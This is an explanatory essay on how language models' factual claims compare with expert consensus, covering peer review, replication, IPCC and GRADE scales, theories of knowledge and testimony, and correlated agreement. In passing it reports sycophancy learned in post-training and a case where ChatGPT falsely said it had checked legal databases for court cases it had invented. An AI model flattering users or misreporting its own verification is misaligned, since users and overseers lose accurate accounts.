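# How the truth claims of language models compare with expert consensus

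## What lies behind an expert consensus, and what lies behind a model's answer?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people now ask them factual questions about medicine, climate or history that they once took to a specialist, a textbook or an encyclopaedia. An expert consensus is broad agreement among the qualified people who study a question, which they reach through research and mutual criticism. A model and a body of experts may give the same answer in the same words, for instance that human activity is warming the climate, but they arrive at it in very different ways.

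### How experts come to agree

Agreement on a scientific question usually grows out of separate investigations. Research groups collect their own data, publish, and criticise one another's work, and over the years their results may converge. Journals also screen papers through peer review, in which an editor asks a few specialists whether the design suits the question, the statistics are sound and the conclusions follow from the results.

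Passing peer review means only that a handful of specialists saw no disqualifying fault in a paper. Reviewers work mostly from the manuscript. They seldom have the data or the software code, as *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, an article on mistakes in published statistics, notes, so they cannot check the most important parts of an analysis, and they would hardly have time to. They also miss many faults that are visible in the text. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on peer review and predatory publishers, describes an experiment in which researchers put nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The average reviewer found about three or fewer. When Godlee, Gale and Martyn planted eight errors in a paper in 1998, no reviewer found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*. In another test, cited in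 *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, 68% of reviewers failed to notice that a fictitious paper's results did not support its conclusions. These figures describe single reviewers, and most papers have several, so fewer errors presumably survive the whole process.

Replication is a harder test, in which other researchers ask the same question again with new data. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) reports replications of 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Weighted by paper, 49.3% replicated, meaning that the new data gave a statistically significant result in the same pattern as the original. The median effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10. Small samples do not explain the failures, since the median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original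 size. Some shrinkage was inevitable because the team chose only positive results to repeat. The success rate also depends on how success is defined, and thirteen definitions gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. A replication can also fail because the second team changed something that mattered. Still, the result is consistent with earlier ones. The New York Times (2026) reports that a project on 100 psychology papers matched the original result 39% of the time, and that fewer than half of 50 experiments in cancer biology were successfully replicated.

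The replications were part of a larger programme called SCORE. In another part of it, at least five analysts reanalysed the original data from each of 100 papers as they thought best. The Center for Open Science reported in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) that 74% of these analyses reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or an unclear one, and 2% reached the opposite conclusion. Competent people can therefore disagree about a single dataset even without differing in theory. The programme also gives a reason to value expert judgement above the mere fact that a finding was published. Human forecasters, working in two different formats, predicted which findings would replicate with success rates of 76% and 78% on the best-performing measures. Three automated systems built for the same task did not predict replication consistently.

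No single study is strong evidence on its own, so experts combine studies. In a systematic review, the reviewers define a question and search the literature by a stated method. They then select studies by published rules, extract the data, appraise the quality of each study and assess the evidence as a whole. Cochrane, an international collaboration, coordinates such reviews in health care.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, works on a far larger scale. For the physical-science volume of its Sixth Assessment Report, 234 volunteer authors assessed some 14,000 publications and 1,891 experts reviewed the drafts, according to the IPCC. Experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second. The authors must answer every comment in writing, and the panel later publishes the drafts, comments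 and answers. The IPCC (2024) counted 206,478 comments on the whole sixth assessment. Finally, governments approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line, so its wording is partly negotiated.

An official statement of consensus is always somewhat older than the research because it takes years to produce. In *Background material*, a briefing written for two IPCC workshops but not endorsed by the panel, Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues (2026) say that a report takes three to four years to produce, while the climate literature doubles every five to six. The IPCC (2026) scheduled expert review of the first draft of its next physical-science volume for August to October 2026.

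### Two scales for stating how sure the experts are

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out how IPCC authors should choose the level of confidence they attach to a finding. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and the agreement as low, medium or high. From these two ratings they judge confidence on a five-level scale from very low to very high. The same pair of ratings can yield different levels, but confidence rises as either rating rises. If agreement is low and evidence limited, authors give only the two ratings. They may state a finding as fact when the evidence is overwhelming.

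Confidence on this scale is separate from probability, which authors report on a likelihood scale when they can quantify their uncertainty. On that scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. "About as likely as not" covers 33% to 66%, and authors may not use it to hide a lack of knowledge. A finding can therefore carry high confidence and a middling probability. For example, meteorologists can be very sure that the chance of above-average rainfall next month is about 50%.

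Mastrandrea and colleagues also warned that a group tends to converge on a view and then become overconfident in it, and suggested that authors write down their own assessments before any discussion. In *Confident, likely, or both?*, Janzwood noted complaints that authors had applied the scale inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report and that the boundaries between its vocabularies were unclear.

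Medicine mostly uses GRADE, a system that more than 100 organisations have adopted, among them the World Health Organization. It has four levels of evidence certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, explain the procedure for Cochrane's reviewers. Evidence from randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, starts at high. Evidence from observational studies normally starts at low, because the people who chose a treatment may differ from those who did not. Reviewers then lower the grade for any of five reasons:

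- risk of bias in the way researchers ran the studies;
- unexplained inconsistency between results;
- indirectness, as when the patients studied differ from those in question;
- imprecision, usually from small numbers;
- publication bias, the tendency of unwelcome results to stay unpublished.

Experts can raise the grade of observational evidence if the effect is large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have made it look smaller.

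Each grade applies to a single outcome, as in a Cochrane review of compression stockings on long flights. The table shows the review's grades and what each level means. The definitions come from Cochrane's *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021) and *Assessing certainty of evidence*, a guide from Australia's health research council, NHMRC.

| Certainty | Meaning | Outcome in the stockings review |
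|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect lies close to the estimate, with great confidence | Symptomless clots in deep veins (9 studies) |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close, but could differ substantially | Clots in surface veins (8 studies); the data allow for a small increase |
| Low | The true effect may differ substantially | Swelling (6 studies), on an unvalidated scale without blinding |
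| Very low | The true effect probably differs substantially | None |

GRADE also leaves room for judgement. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Core GRADE 4* that one review team will call a study high-risk for a single flaw and another only after three, and that nobody knows which threshold is right. GRADE does not count experts. Its term "inconsistency" refers to studies that conflict, whereas agreement is one of the two components of the IPCC scale.

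### How a language model comes to state a claim

A model acquires most of its factual content in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text. The training text runs to trillions of words and includes journal articles and reference works, but also news, advertising, forum posts, fiction and jokes. Developers filter it and give some sources more weight, but no one grades the evidence for each statement the way Cochrane does for an outcome.

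Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text accurately. Suppose a question appears many times in the training data, followed by answer A in 70% of cases and B in 30%. If the model assigns probability *q* to A, its average penalty is −0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*), which is smallest at *q* = 0.7 whether or not A is true.

Real pretraining is more complicated than this in two ways. The prediction depends on the surrounding words, so a question in the style of a medical journal gets a different continuation from the same question in the style of a gossip forum. A model also learns patterns that let it answer questions no document has answered, much as someone who has learned to add can handle new sums. But how often something appears in the training data still affects a model's answers. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023), in *CLIMATEX*, mention earlier work by Chang and colleagues, who asked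 models to fill in missing names in passages from books and found that the models did better on books that appeared more often in their training data.

Lacombe and colleagues' own experiment shows the same influence on a statement of consensus. They took 8,094 sentences from the IPCC's sixth assessment, removed the confidence labels, and asked three models to supply them for a test set of 300. The best model, GPT-4, got 47% right, compared with 36% for three non-experts, and all three models overstated findings of low and medium confidence. The researchers also measured how far a model's ratings rose as the IPCC's ratings rose, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. After seeing a few worked examples, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 0.435 on the physical-science report, which came out before its training data ended, and 0.189 on two reports that came out afterwards. This suggests that the model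 was recalling the text more than weighing evidence, although the reports also cover different subjects. The models date from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

Next, in post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers, and then on judgements of its own answers. Commonly, raters pick the better of two responses, and a second model learns to give each response a score *r*, such that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)). Developers then train the language model to favour high-scoring responses. This improves accuracy to the extent that raters can recognise true answers and prefer them. It can also teach sycophancy, a tendency to shift the answer towards what the user seems to want. In mathematics and programming, developers can often use a program to check answers and so reward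 correctness directly, but few questions in medicine or history can be checked this way.

Many systems add retrieval, which lets the model answer from documents found by search as well as from its training. The search typically converts the question and the documents into lists of numbers, picks the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's, and gives the model passages from them along with the question. The answer can then draw on work that appeared after training ended, and it can cite its sources. Skea and colleagues consider this traceability the main strength of retrieval for climate assessment, but caution that the search may confuse distinct scientific concepts and that errors in one step carry over into the next. If the search finds the Cochrane review on stockings, the user benefits from the review's grades only if the model reports them.

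Skea and colleagues go further and argue that models cannot assess the rigour of a study or assign confidence levels because of their architecture. They support this claim with little testing, and tests of newer models may prove them wrong. Their point about records is stronger, because a reader who doubts an IPCC finding can look up the authors' account of the evidence, the reviewers' objections and the replies, while a sentence that a model produces from its training alone has no such record.

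### Truth, acceptance and repetition

People easily confuse three quantities when they judge an answer: the probability that it is true given the available evidence, the share of experts who accept it, and the share of passages on the question that give it. Research and criticism tend to bring the share of experts into line with the evidence, which is why expert agreement counts as evidence. Pretraining ties a model's output to how often the answer appears in text. When experts are right and most writers follow them, all three quantities are high, so there is no need to distinguish them.

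A model's training text can conflict with expert consensus when a misconception is popular. The claim that people use only a tenth of their brains is false, and neuroscientists reject it, yet books, films and advertisements have repeated it for generations. A model trained on that material will also have been trained on many pages that debunk the claim, so it won't necessarily repeat the error. Its answer depends on the balance of the text, the wording of the question and later training.

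A claim can have wide support among experts and appear often in text even when the evidence for it is weak. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of surgery for a slipped disc in the lower back, using evidence from a 2007 review. The analysis of whether surgery relieves symptoms after a year or more rested on a single trial. Its organisers had not properly concealed which treatment the next patient would get, and the surgeon, who knew who had had the operation, rated the results on a crude scale. Even if nine in ten surgeons believed in the long-term benefit and most patient leaflets included the claim, that trial would justify little confidence in it. The claim might still be true, and better trials could show it.

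Physicists agree on the equations of quantum mechanics and on what the equations predict, but disagree about what happens in a measurement. Some think a spread-out quantum state collapses to a single result, while others think every result occurs, each in its own branch of the world. Introductory textbooks mostly teach collapse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of specialists favoured collapse and 80% of textbook passages described it. Neither number would be the probability that collapse is real, since the first is just the share of specialists who hold a view and the second reflects what teachers find convenient as much as what they believe.

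### Settled, uncertain and contested questions

A question is settled when experts agree on an answer, uncertain when they agree that the evidence is too weak to give one, and contested when they hold different answers. It is settled that human activity is warming the climate. The long-term benefit of disc surgery was uncertain according to that 2007 review, and the nature of quantum measurement is contested. A contested question can still have a majority answer, which most people in a group hold even if a large minority disagrees, and a model that states only that answer makes the question look settled.

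The official scales do not correspond exactly to these categories. "Limited evidence, high agreement" in an IPCC report may mean that a few studies all point the same way, whether or not experts think those studies are enough. A low GRADE rating likewise describes the evidence, and specialists who accept the rating may still disagree about what to believe. The categories also apply to precise questions rather than whole topics. For example, the stockings review left little doubt about symptomless clots but considerable doubt about swelling.

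Some disagreements are about values rather than facts. The stockings review estimated that, among travellers at low risk, stockings cut symptomless clots from 10 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. More trials could overturn that estimate, but they could not settle whether nine fewer symptomless clots are worth a thousand people's discomfort, which is a question of values. Research often involves both kinds of question. Reviewers must decide which outcomes matter enough to patients to measure, and Mastrandrea and colleagues note that authors can frame a finding to avoid either false alarms or missed dangers, with drawbacks either way. For a related reason, the GRADE handbook defines "confidence" differently for reviews, where it concerns whether an estimate is close to the truth, and for guidelines, where it concerns whether the estimate is good enough to support a recommendation. If a survey found that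 80% of vein specialists wear the stockings when they fly, the result would mostly reflect how those specialists weigh comfort against a small risk, and a traveller who accepted every figure in the review could still decide not to wear stockings.

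## Can a language model have knowledge or pass it on?

A zoologist who tells a child that platypuses are mammals knows that they are, and the child can come to know it by listening. If a language model gives the child the same answer, it is less clear that the model knows anything, because philosophers disagree about what knowledge is. Whether the child can learn from the model is a separate question, since people can learn from things that know nothing, as they learn the temperature from a thermometer.

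### Definitions of knowledge, applied to one answer

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) restated five definitions of knowledge from epistemology as conditions that a language model could meet or fail. They illustrated the definitions by asking Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, questions about platypuses.

The simplest definition of knowledge, which Crispin Sartwell defended in 1992, is true belief. Sartwell needed no further conditions because he set a high standard for belief. He did not count a guess as a belief, and he required a belief to fit into a system of other beliefs. Fierro and colleagues therefore require a model to have high confidence in a statement *p* compared with the alternatives, to believe whatever follows logically from *p*, and to believe nothing that implies *p* is false. Llama-3 correctly answered that platypuses are mammals, have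 fur and lay eggs, but it also answered that mammals do not lay eggs. The two answers about eggs imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the researchers concluded that, on this definition, Llama-3 did not know that platypuses are mammals.

That verdict seems harsh. When people say that mammals don't lay eggs, they mean it as a generalisation with exceptions, like "birds fly". When the researchers asked Llama-3 to explain its answer step by step, it wrote that platypuses are monotremes, mammals that lay eggs. People don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs either, so few people would know much by this standard.

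Under a looser definition, which Fierro and colleagues draw from J. L. Austin, a belief is knowledge if it usually leads to correct conclusions on relevant matters. Llama-3's belief that mammals don't lay eggs meets this definition, because mammals hardly ever do. Most tests of models' factual knowledge are less demanding than either definition. A model passes if it fills in a blank correctly, although it may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin and then give Hamburg when the sentence is worded differently.

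Knowledge is traditionally defined as justified true belief. For Fierro and colleagues, a model's belief is justified if someone can obtain a rationale for it, for instance by tracing it to training text or having the model reason in steps. Llama-3's explanation listed warm blood, fur and milk as marks of a mammal, attributed all three to the platypus, and treated the eggs as an exception. They concluded that, on this definition, Llama-3 knew that the platypus is a mammal. The explanation also wrongly described venomous spurs as a feature of some reptiles, but the conclusion did not depend on that. A bigger worry is that a model might write a sound explanation that played no part in producing its answer.

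Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that a justified belief can be true by luck. In an example from Roderick Chisholm, a man mistakes a dog for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. He is right, but only because there is a real sheep elsewhere in the field, out of his sight. A model that uses retrieval can be in a similar position. Suppose its search finds the platypus entry in a zoology reference work that is nearly always right, but an editor has pasted the otter's classification into that entry by mistake. The model answers that the platypus is a mammal and cites the entry. The answer is true and has a respectable source, but if the editor had pasted in the duck's classification, the model would have called the platypus a bird. Most philosophers would deny that this is knowledge.

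Reliabilists, following Alvin Goldman (1979), judge a belief by how it arose. On a simple version of their view, a true belief is knowledge if it came from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can give reasons. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila 2025) distinguishes reliably transmitting truths from reflectively understanding why they are true, and a model might do the first without the second. It is hard to say which process to assess, because a model could be reliable about animals and unreliable about paintings. According to *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, by Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, ChatGPT dated the Mona Lisa to 1815 in March 2023, nearly three centuries after Leonardo's death, but by July it gave 1502. Simple reliabilism also gets the otter case wrong, because consulting a good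 reference work is a reliable process. Reliabilists therefore usually add a condition to exclude luck.

Virtue definitions of knowledge exclude beliefs that are true by luck. Linda Zagzebski defines knowledge as belief that arises from acts of intellectual virtue, meaning that believers reach the truth because they aimed at it well. In the otter case, the model reached the truth because the editor's slip happened to be harmless. Fierro and colleagues take Zagzebski's condition to require that only truthfulness motivate the model's belief, and they admit that nobody yet knows how to test this. They suggest using a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, to see whether the model distinguishes reliable training text from unreliable text. A model could have a virtue in Ernest Sosa's sense, because he requires no motive and counts any quality that helps its owner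 reach more truth than error.

Timothy Williamson treats knowledge as basic and denies that it can be analysed into belief plus other conditions. Fierro and colleagues translate this into a definition on which a model knows *p* when its "knowledge bank" includes *p*. The translation is loose, because Williamson holds that nobody can know a falsehood. If the bank contains whatever the model outputs, Llama-3 counts as knowing even the false statements it produces, and the researchers advise against using the definition in that form.

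### What philosophers and computer scientists think

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, of whom about half called themselves philosophers and 36% computer scientists. Respondents rated an informal statement of each definition from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). In the table, "agreed" means a rating of 4 or 5 and "disagreed" a rating of 1 or 2.

| Knowledge is... | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
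|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| A basic state | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Belief from intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Belief that yields correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

Only 11% of the philosophers thought that language models know things now, and 54% thought that they do not. The computer scientists split almost evenly, with 34% for and 31% against. More respondents thought that models could know things in theory, including 24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists. Few denied that non-human entities can know things (22% of philosophers and 7% of computer scientists).

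The sample was small (11% of the philosophers is about six people) and self-selected, since the researchers recruited volunteers through mailing lists and personal contacts. The wording may also have affected the ratings. The researchers suspect that the word "useful" put people off the definition based on predictions, and their version of Sartwell's definition left out the demanding account of belief that makes it plausible. The answers date from 2024 and concern the models of that time. Still, they suggest that the philosophers' doubts are related to their choice of definition, since the one they liked best is also the hardest to apply to a computer program.

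More recent papers still disagree. Mugleston, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemology in the Age of Large Language Models*, argue that "knowledge" is the best word for a model's compressed internal representations. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people and models arrive at judgements differently, even when their outputs are similar.

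### The case against learning from a model's word

In philosophy, testimony is the passing on of a claim by one party's saying it to another. Experts depend on it as much as anyone. John Hardwig argued in *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991) that scientists must rely on colleagues whose evidence they have neither the time nor the training to check, so that what they know rests partly on other people's honesty and competence. Several philosophers deny that a model can take part in this exchange. Their case, put together from several authors, runs as follows:

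1. A listener gains knowledge by testimony only if a speaker testifies.
2. To testify, a speaker must intend to inform, assert the claim and be answerable for its truth.
3. A language model has no intentions, makes no assertions and cannot answer for anything.
4. Therefore nobody gains knowledge by testimony from a language model.

*AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) surveys the support for these requirements. On intention, Elizabeth Fricker calls automated railway announcements "fake testimony" because they sound like a person making a statement when no one is making one. On responsibility, Sanford Goldberg observes that when a computer gives out false information, people blame the programmer or the user. Some philosophers also require that the listener can trust the speaker, and not just rely on them as one relies on a machine.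 Annette Baier's test for this kind of trust is whether the other party could betray the listener, as a friend could.

*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) defends the requirement of assertion on separate grounds. It follows the philosopher Robert Brandom in treating an assertion as an action, and concludes that only a moral agent can give reasons to others. If a machine cannot be held responsible for its actions, it cannot be held accountable for the worth of its statements either. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari, 2025) emphasises instead that cooperative speakers care about getting things right for the person they are talking to, which is a form of respect.

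The conclusion follows from the premises, but it rules out only one way of gaining knowledge. To show that the child learns nothing from the model, the critics also need to show that its output gives the child no other ground for belief. Fricker's own example suggests that the output might provide one. Fricker accepts that a passenger who discovers that the announcer is a machine still has good reason to believe the announcement.

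### Indifference to truth

A second argument is that models produce "bullshit," the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical term for what someone says without caring whether it is true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it, a bullshitter can ignore it. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* applies the term to ChatGPT on the ground that the program cannot care about anything, including truth.

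Defenders of the view that language models produce bullshit consider two cases. If a model has no intentions, it does not intend to convey truths. If it has something like intentions, they come from its design, which is to produce text that resembles human writing. True sentences are often likely continuations of a text, so a model will be right more often than chance, but so will many human bullshitters. Some defenders distinguish "soft" bullshit, which merely lacks concern for truth, from "hard" bullshit, in which the speaker also wants to mislead the audience about what they are doing. The soft charge is easier to establish because it requires no view about whether a model has a mind.

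In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, published in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, Mizrahi (2025) argues that neither bullshit machines nor systems that cannot take responsibility for their outputs deserve the respect owed to an epistemic authority. An epistemic authority is someone who knows or understands much more about a subject than a novice, so the novice may defer to them.

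Even if a language model is indifferent to truth, it doesn't follow that its answers are untrustworthy. A thermometer is indifferent to the temperature, but people trust it because the temperature controls its reading. Whether users can trust a model similarly depends on how strongly the facts influence its answers. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) blames post-training for rewarding apparent sincerity over accuracy, but developers can change what they reward. In much of mathematics and programming, they already reward correctness itself, which ties the output to the truth whether or not the model cares about it.

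In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus makes the stronger claim that a chatbot has a model of discourse but no model of the world that discourse describes. One apparent counterexample is Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on records of Othello games and which developed an internal representation of the board. Magnus replies that a general chatbot's training text also covers the history of the game and Shakespeare's play, and that any such material can interfere with its choice of move. A general model may therefore play Othello poorly, but this does not show that it has no representation of the board. Experiments on whether models represent truth separately from common opinion bear more directly on Magnus's claim.

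### Three replies

Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist teacher, in *Learning from Words* (2008), challenges the idea that speakers can pass on only what they know. The teacher rejects evolution on religious grounds but thinks she has a duty to teach what the evidence best supports. She prepares her lessons from reliable books and tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She does not believe this, so on most definitions she does not know it, yet her pupils seem to learn it from her. For Lackey, the reliability of a speaker's statements matters more than the speaker's beliefs.

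If that is right, a model's lack of belief does not by itself prevent a user from learning from it. But the example does not show that users can learn from a model, because the teacher chose her sources, intends to inform the class and would have to answer for a mistake. Lackey herself restricts testimony to persons, as Freiman points out. A model's defenders must therefore argue that the pupils could have learned just as well from reliable statements that did not come from such a person.

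Freiman proposes keeping the ordinary concept of testimony for people and adding another, "AI-testimony". A person gains knowledge this way if an AI generates an output that states or implies a true proposition, no other human is directly involved in producing it, and the person experiences the output much as they would a human's statement. Questions of intention and responsibility then concern the people and institutions behind the system. As a definition of knowledge, this is too broad because none of the conditions requires reliability. A program that assembled sentences at random would give its user knowledge whenever it happened to produce a true one. Freiman's concept describes how such beliefs arise, but a theory of knowledge would also need a condition that excludes beliefs that are true only by luck.

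It may be simpler to treat a model as an instrument. In *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, Freiman (2023) reviews three accounts of how people gain knowledge from instruments. Lehrer requires users to accept that the instrument is trustworthy and to be able to defend that view against objections. Sosa holds that repeated success gives users inductive grounds for relying on it. Millar emphasises the causal link between an indicator and what it indicates, such as a gauge's needle and the fuel in a tank. Freiman objects that these theories were made for indicators such as needles and lights rather than for sentences, and that they ignore the user's dependence on other people.

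Sosa's account fits a narrow, repeated use of a model better than an open-ended one. A driver can reasonably trust a gauge's next reading after a thousand correct ones, but a thousand correct answers about mammals are little evidence that a model will be right about medieval law. Millar's account also applies only in part. A causal chain runs from platypuses to zoologists, then to text and the model's answer, but if the text repeats a popular misconception, the chain begins with the misconception. Mizrahi reports a related proposal by Hauswald, who would count models as authorities as long as their outputs are reliable enough indicators of truth. That reliability has to be measured separately for each question.

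### Why the usual checks fail

Users seldom have such measurements, so they must judge a model in some other way. Laypeople face a similar problem with human experts, whose reasoning they cannot inspect in detail. Heersmink and colleagues cite Goldman's advice to consider the quality of an expert's arguments, how well those arguments agree with expert consensus, and the expert's standing among colleagues, track record and interests. They think similar checks could help with chatbots, which they regard as "surrogate experts" that cannot testify but can point to what real experts have said.

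Magnus is less hopeful, and examines five ways in which people decide whether to believe something they read online. One is to consider the authority of the source, and Magnus thinks a chatbot has none. In 2023 two lawyers submitted court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, though it had no access to them.

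Readers also use style to judge whether to trust a text. Someone who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics, but a model can acquire the style without the competence. Checking whether an answer is plausible only helps readers reject bad ones. For example, ChatGPT once attributed the "James–Rudner–Douglas thesis", an idea in the philosophy of science, to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, and anyone could see from the name that this was wrong. A plausible answer deserves less trust when it comes from a chatbot than when it comes from a person, because a person will normally indicate whether they are reporting a fact or guessing.

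People can also test a source by asking about something they already know. This works with human sources because it would be a coincidence if a person's competence ended exactly where the questioner's does. But ChatGPT could give a good account of the widely discussed argument from inductive risk and a terrible one of the closely related James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, which only a handful of papers mention by name. The test question could even lead ChatGPT to give a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. Asked about the thesis at the start of a conversation, it replied that it had no information, but after a question about inductive risk it produced several paragraphs that were often badly wrong. Finally, people can compare several sources. Magnus thinks that consulting several chatbots adds little, and that anyone who will consult traditional sources anyway has little need of a chatbot.

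Magnus drew these examples from ChatGPT 3.5, and retrieval has since weakened the point about authority. When a model links to a Cochrane review, the reader has a source with its own authority and can check that the review exists and supports the answer. The objection about uneven competence depends less on the faults of one product. Magnus also doubts that accuracy figures can help, because results for one chatbot do not carry over to another, companies change their models without notice, and answers vary with the wording of the question. These are good reasons to distrust a single overall score, but they do not rule out relying on tests of a particular version on a particular kind of question. Magnus does not claim to have proved that chatbots are untrustworthy, and advises people to trust one only if they can clearly explain why. A good record on similar questions, together with a source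 the user has opened, would be such a reason.

### Disputes about words and disputes about what to do

Suppose two philosophers agree on how Llama-3 produces its answers and how often those answers are right, but one reserves the word "knowledge" for virtuous believers and the other applies it to any reliable true representation. They will disagree about whether Llama-3 knows that platypuses are mammals, but neither has a reason to give a child different advice about relying on its answer. Much of the argument about whether to speak of testimony or AI-testimony is verbal in the same way, and part of the dispute over expertise probably is too. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) uses virtue-based accounts to deny that AI systems can have genuine expertise, while DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, accepts that a model can be a credible expert in limited circumstances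 but not an ordinary testifier. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026) calls such systems "pseudoexperts" and points out that people still have to choose which of them to rely on, just as they choose among human experts.

The choice between the terms "hallucination" and "bullshit" has some practical importance. "Hallucination" suggests that a process that normally perceives the facts has gone wrong, but a model generates its true and false sentences in the same way. A user who understands this will not expect a false answer to look different from a true one.

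Other disagreements affect what a user should believe. If Sparrow et al. are right that only something that can be held accountable can give reasons, a user should not believe anything on a model's word alone, however accurate the model is. If it is enough for a model to indicate the truth reliably, the user may believe it on the kinds of question where tests have shown it to be accurate. This second view, which treats the model as an instrument, is more convincing here, since people rightly believe thermometers and station announcements, which cannot be held accountable. But it gives no reason to believe a model on questions where nobody has tested it.

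It also matters whether users can check an answer. The University of Kent essay *Learning from AI's Bullshit* compares a made-up remark about Monet's *Haystacks* with a friend's lie about having slept three hours. A listener can look at the painting to see whether the remark fits, even after the speaker admits making it up, but has no similar way to check how long the friend slept. In the otter case, a user who opened the cited entry would probably notice that it described the wrong animal, and could then look up the platypus elsewhere.

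Accountability has practical value even if knowledge does not require it. Doctors can lose their licences for careless advice, so patients can trust that their doctors have a reason to be careful. Nobody can sanction a model in this way. Its developer may be liable, but the people who rely on it may also have to answer for its mistakes, as the lawyers did when a judge fined them over the court cases ChatGPT invented.

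## What is agreement worth as evidence, among experts and among models?

A patient who cannot check a doctor's advice can ask a second doctor, and a user who cannot check a model's answer can ask another model. Most people become more confident if the two answers match. The added confidence is justified only if the second answer had a fair chance of being different if the first was wrong. This may be true of two doctors who examined the patient separately, but not of two who looked up the same faulty table.

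### How votes add up

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about juries deciding a yes-or-no question. Suppose each juror has the same chance of being right, this chance is above one half, and the jurors err independently, so one juror's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Then the majority of a jury with an odd number of members is right more often than a single juror, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows.

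If three independent judges are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78% of the time. With eleven such judges, the chance that exactly *k* are right is C(11, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(11 − *k*), where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges from eleven. Adding the chances for six to eleven shows that the majority is right 92% of the time. If ten of the judges copy the eleventh, the verdict is always unanimous but right only 70% of the time. A majority can also be less reliable than its members. If misleading evidence leaves each of eleven independent judges with a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right only 25% of the time.

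Even among ideal judges, the share who accept a claim can differ from the probability that it is true. If judges vote independently, each is right 70% of the time, and the claim is initially as likely to be true as false, each yes vote multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.7/0.3, and each no vote divides them by the same factor. After an 8–3 vote in favor, the odds are (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, so the claim has a nearly 99% probability of being true, although only 73% of the judges accepted it. After a 6–5 vote in favor, the probability is 70%, the same as after a single yes vote.

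Real judges share textbooks, methods and data, so their errors are correlated. The correlation *ρ* is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when the judges always err together. If each vote has variance *v* and every pair of votes has correlation *ρ*, the average of *n* votes has variance *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*, while the average of *m* independent votes has variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges, a measure that comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling:

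*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Eleven judges with a correlation *ρ* of 0.5 provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent judges (11/6). Adding judges with the same correlation cannot raise this number above 1/*ρ*, which is two here.

Two groups with the same effective number can have majorities that are right at different rates. In one group of eleven judges, all of them could repeat one judge's answer on a random half of questions and judge independently on the rest. In a second group of eleven, the judges could share a source that is right 70% of the time, with each judge having a 71% chance of repeating the source on each question and otherwise judging alone. In both groups, every judge is right 70% of the time and the correlation between any two judges is 0.5. In the first group, the majority is right 81% of the time and all eleven are wrong together on 15% of questions. In the second,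 the figures are 70% and 2%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) likewise points out that pairwise correlations between language models do not show how often all of them fail at once, so researchers have to count those cases directly.

### Does a follower's opinion add anything?

A layperson usually has no figure for the correlation between experts and has to judge their independence another way. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and asked whether a thousand followers make the guru's view more credible.

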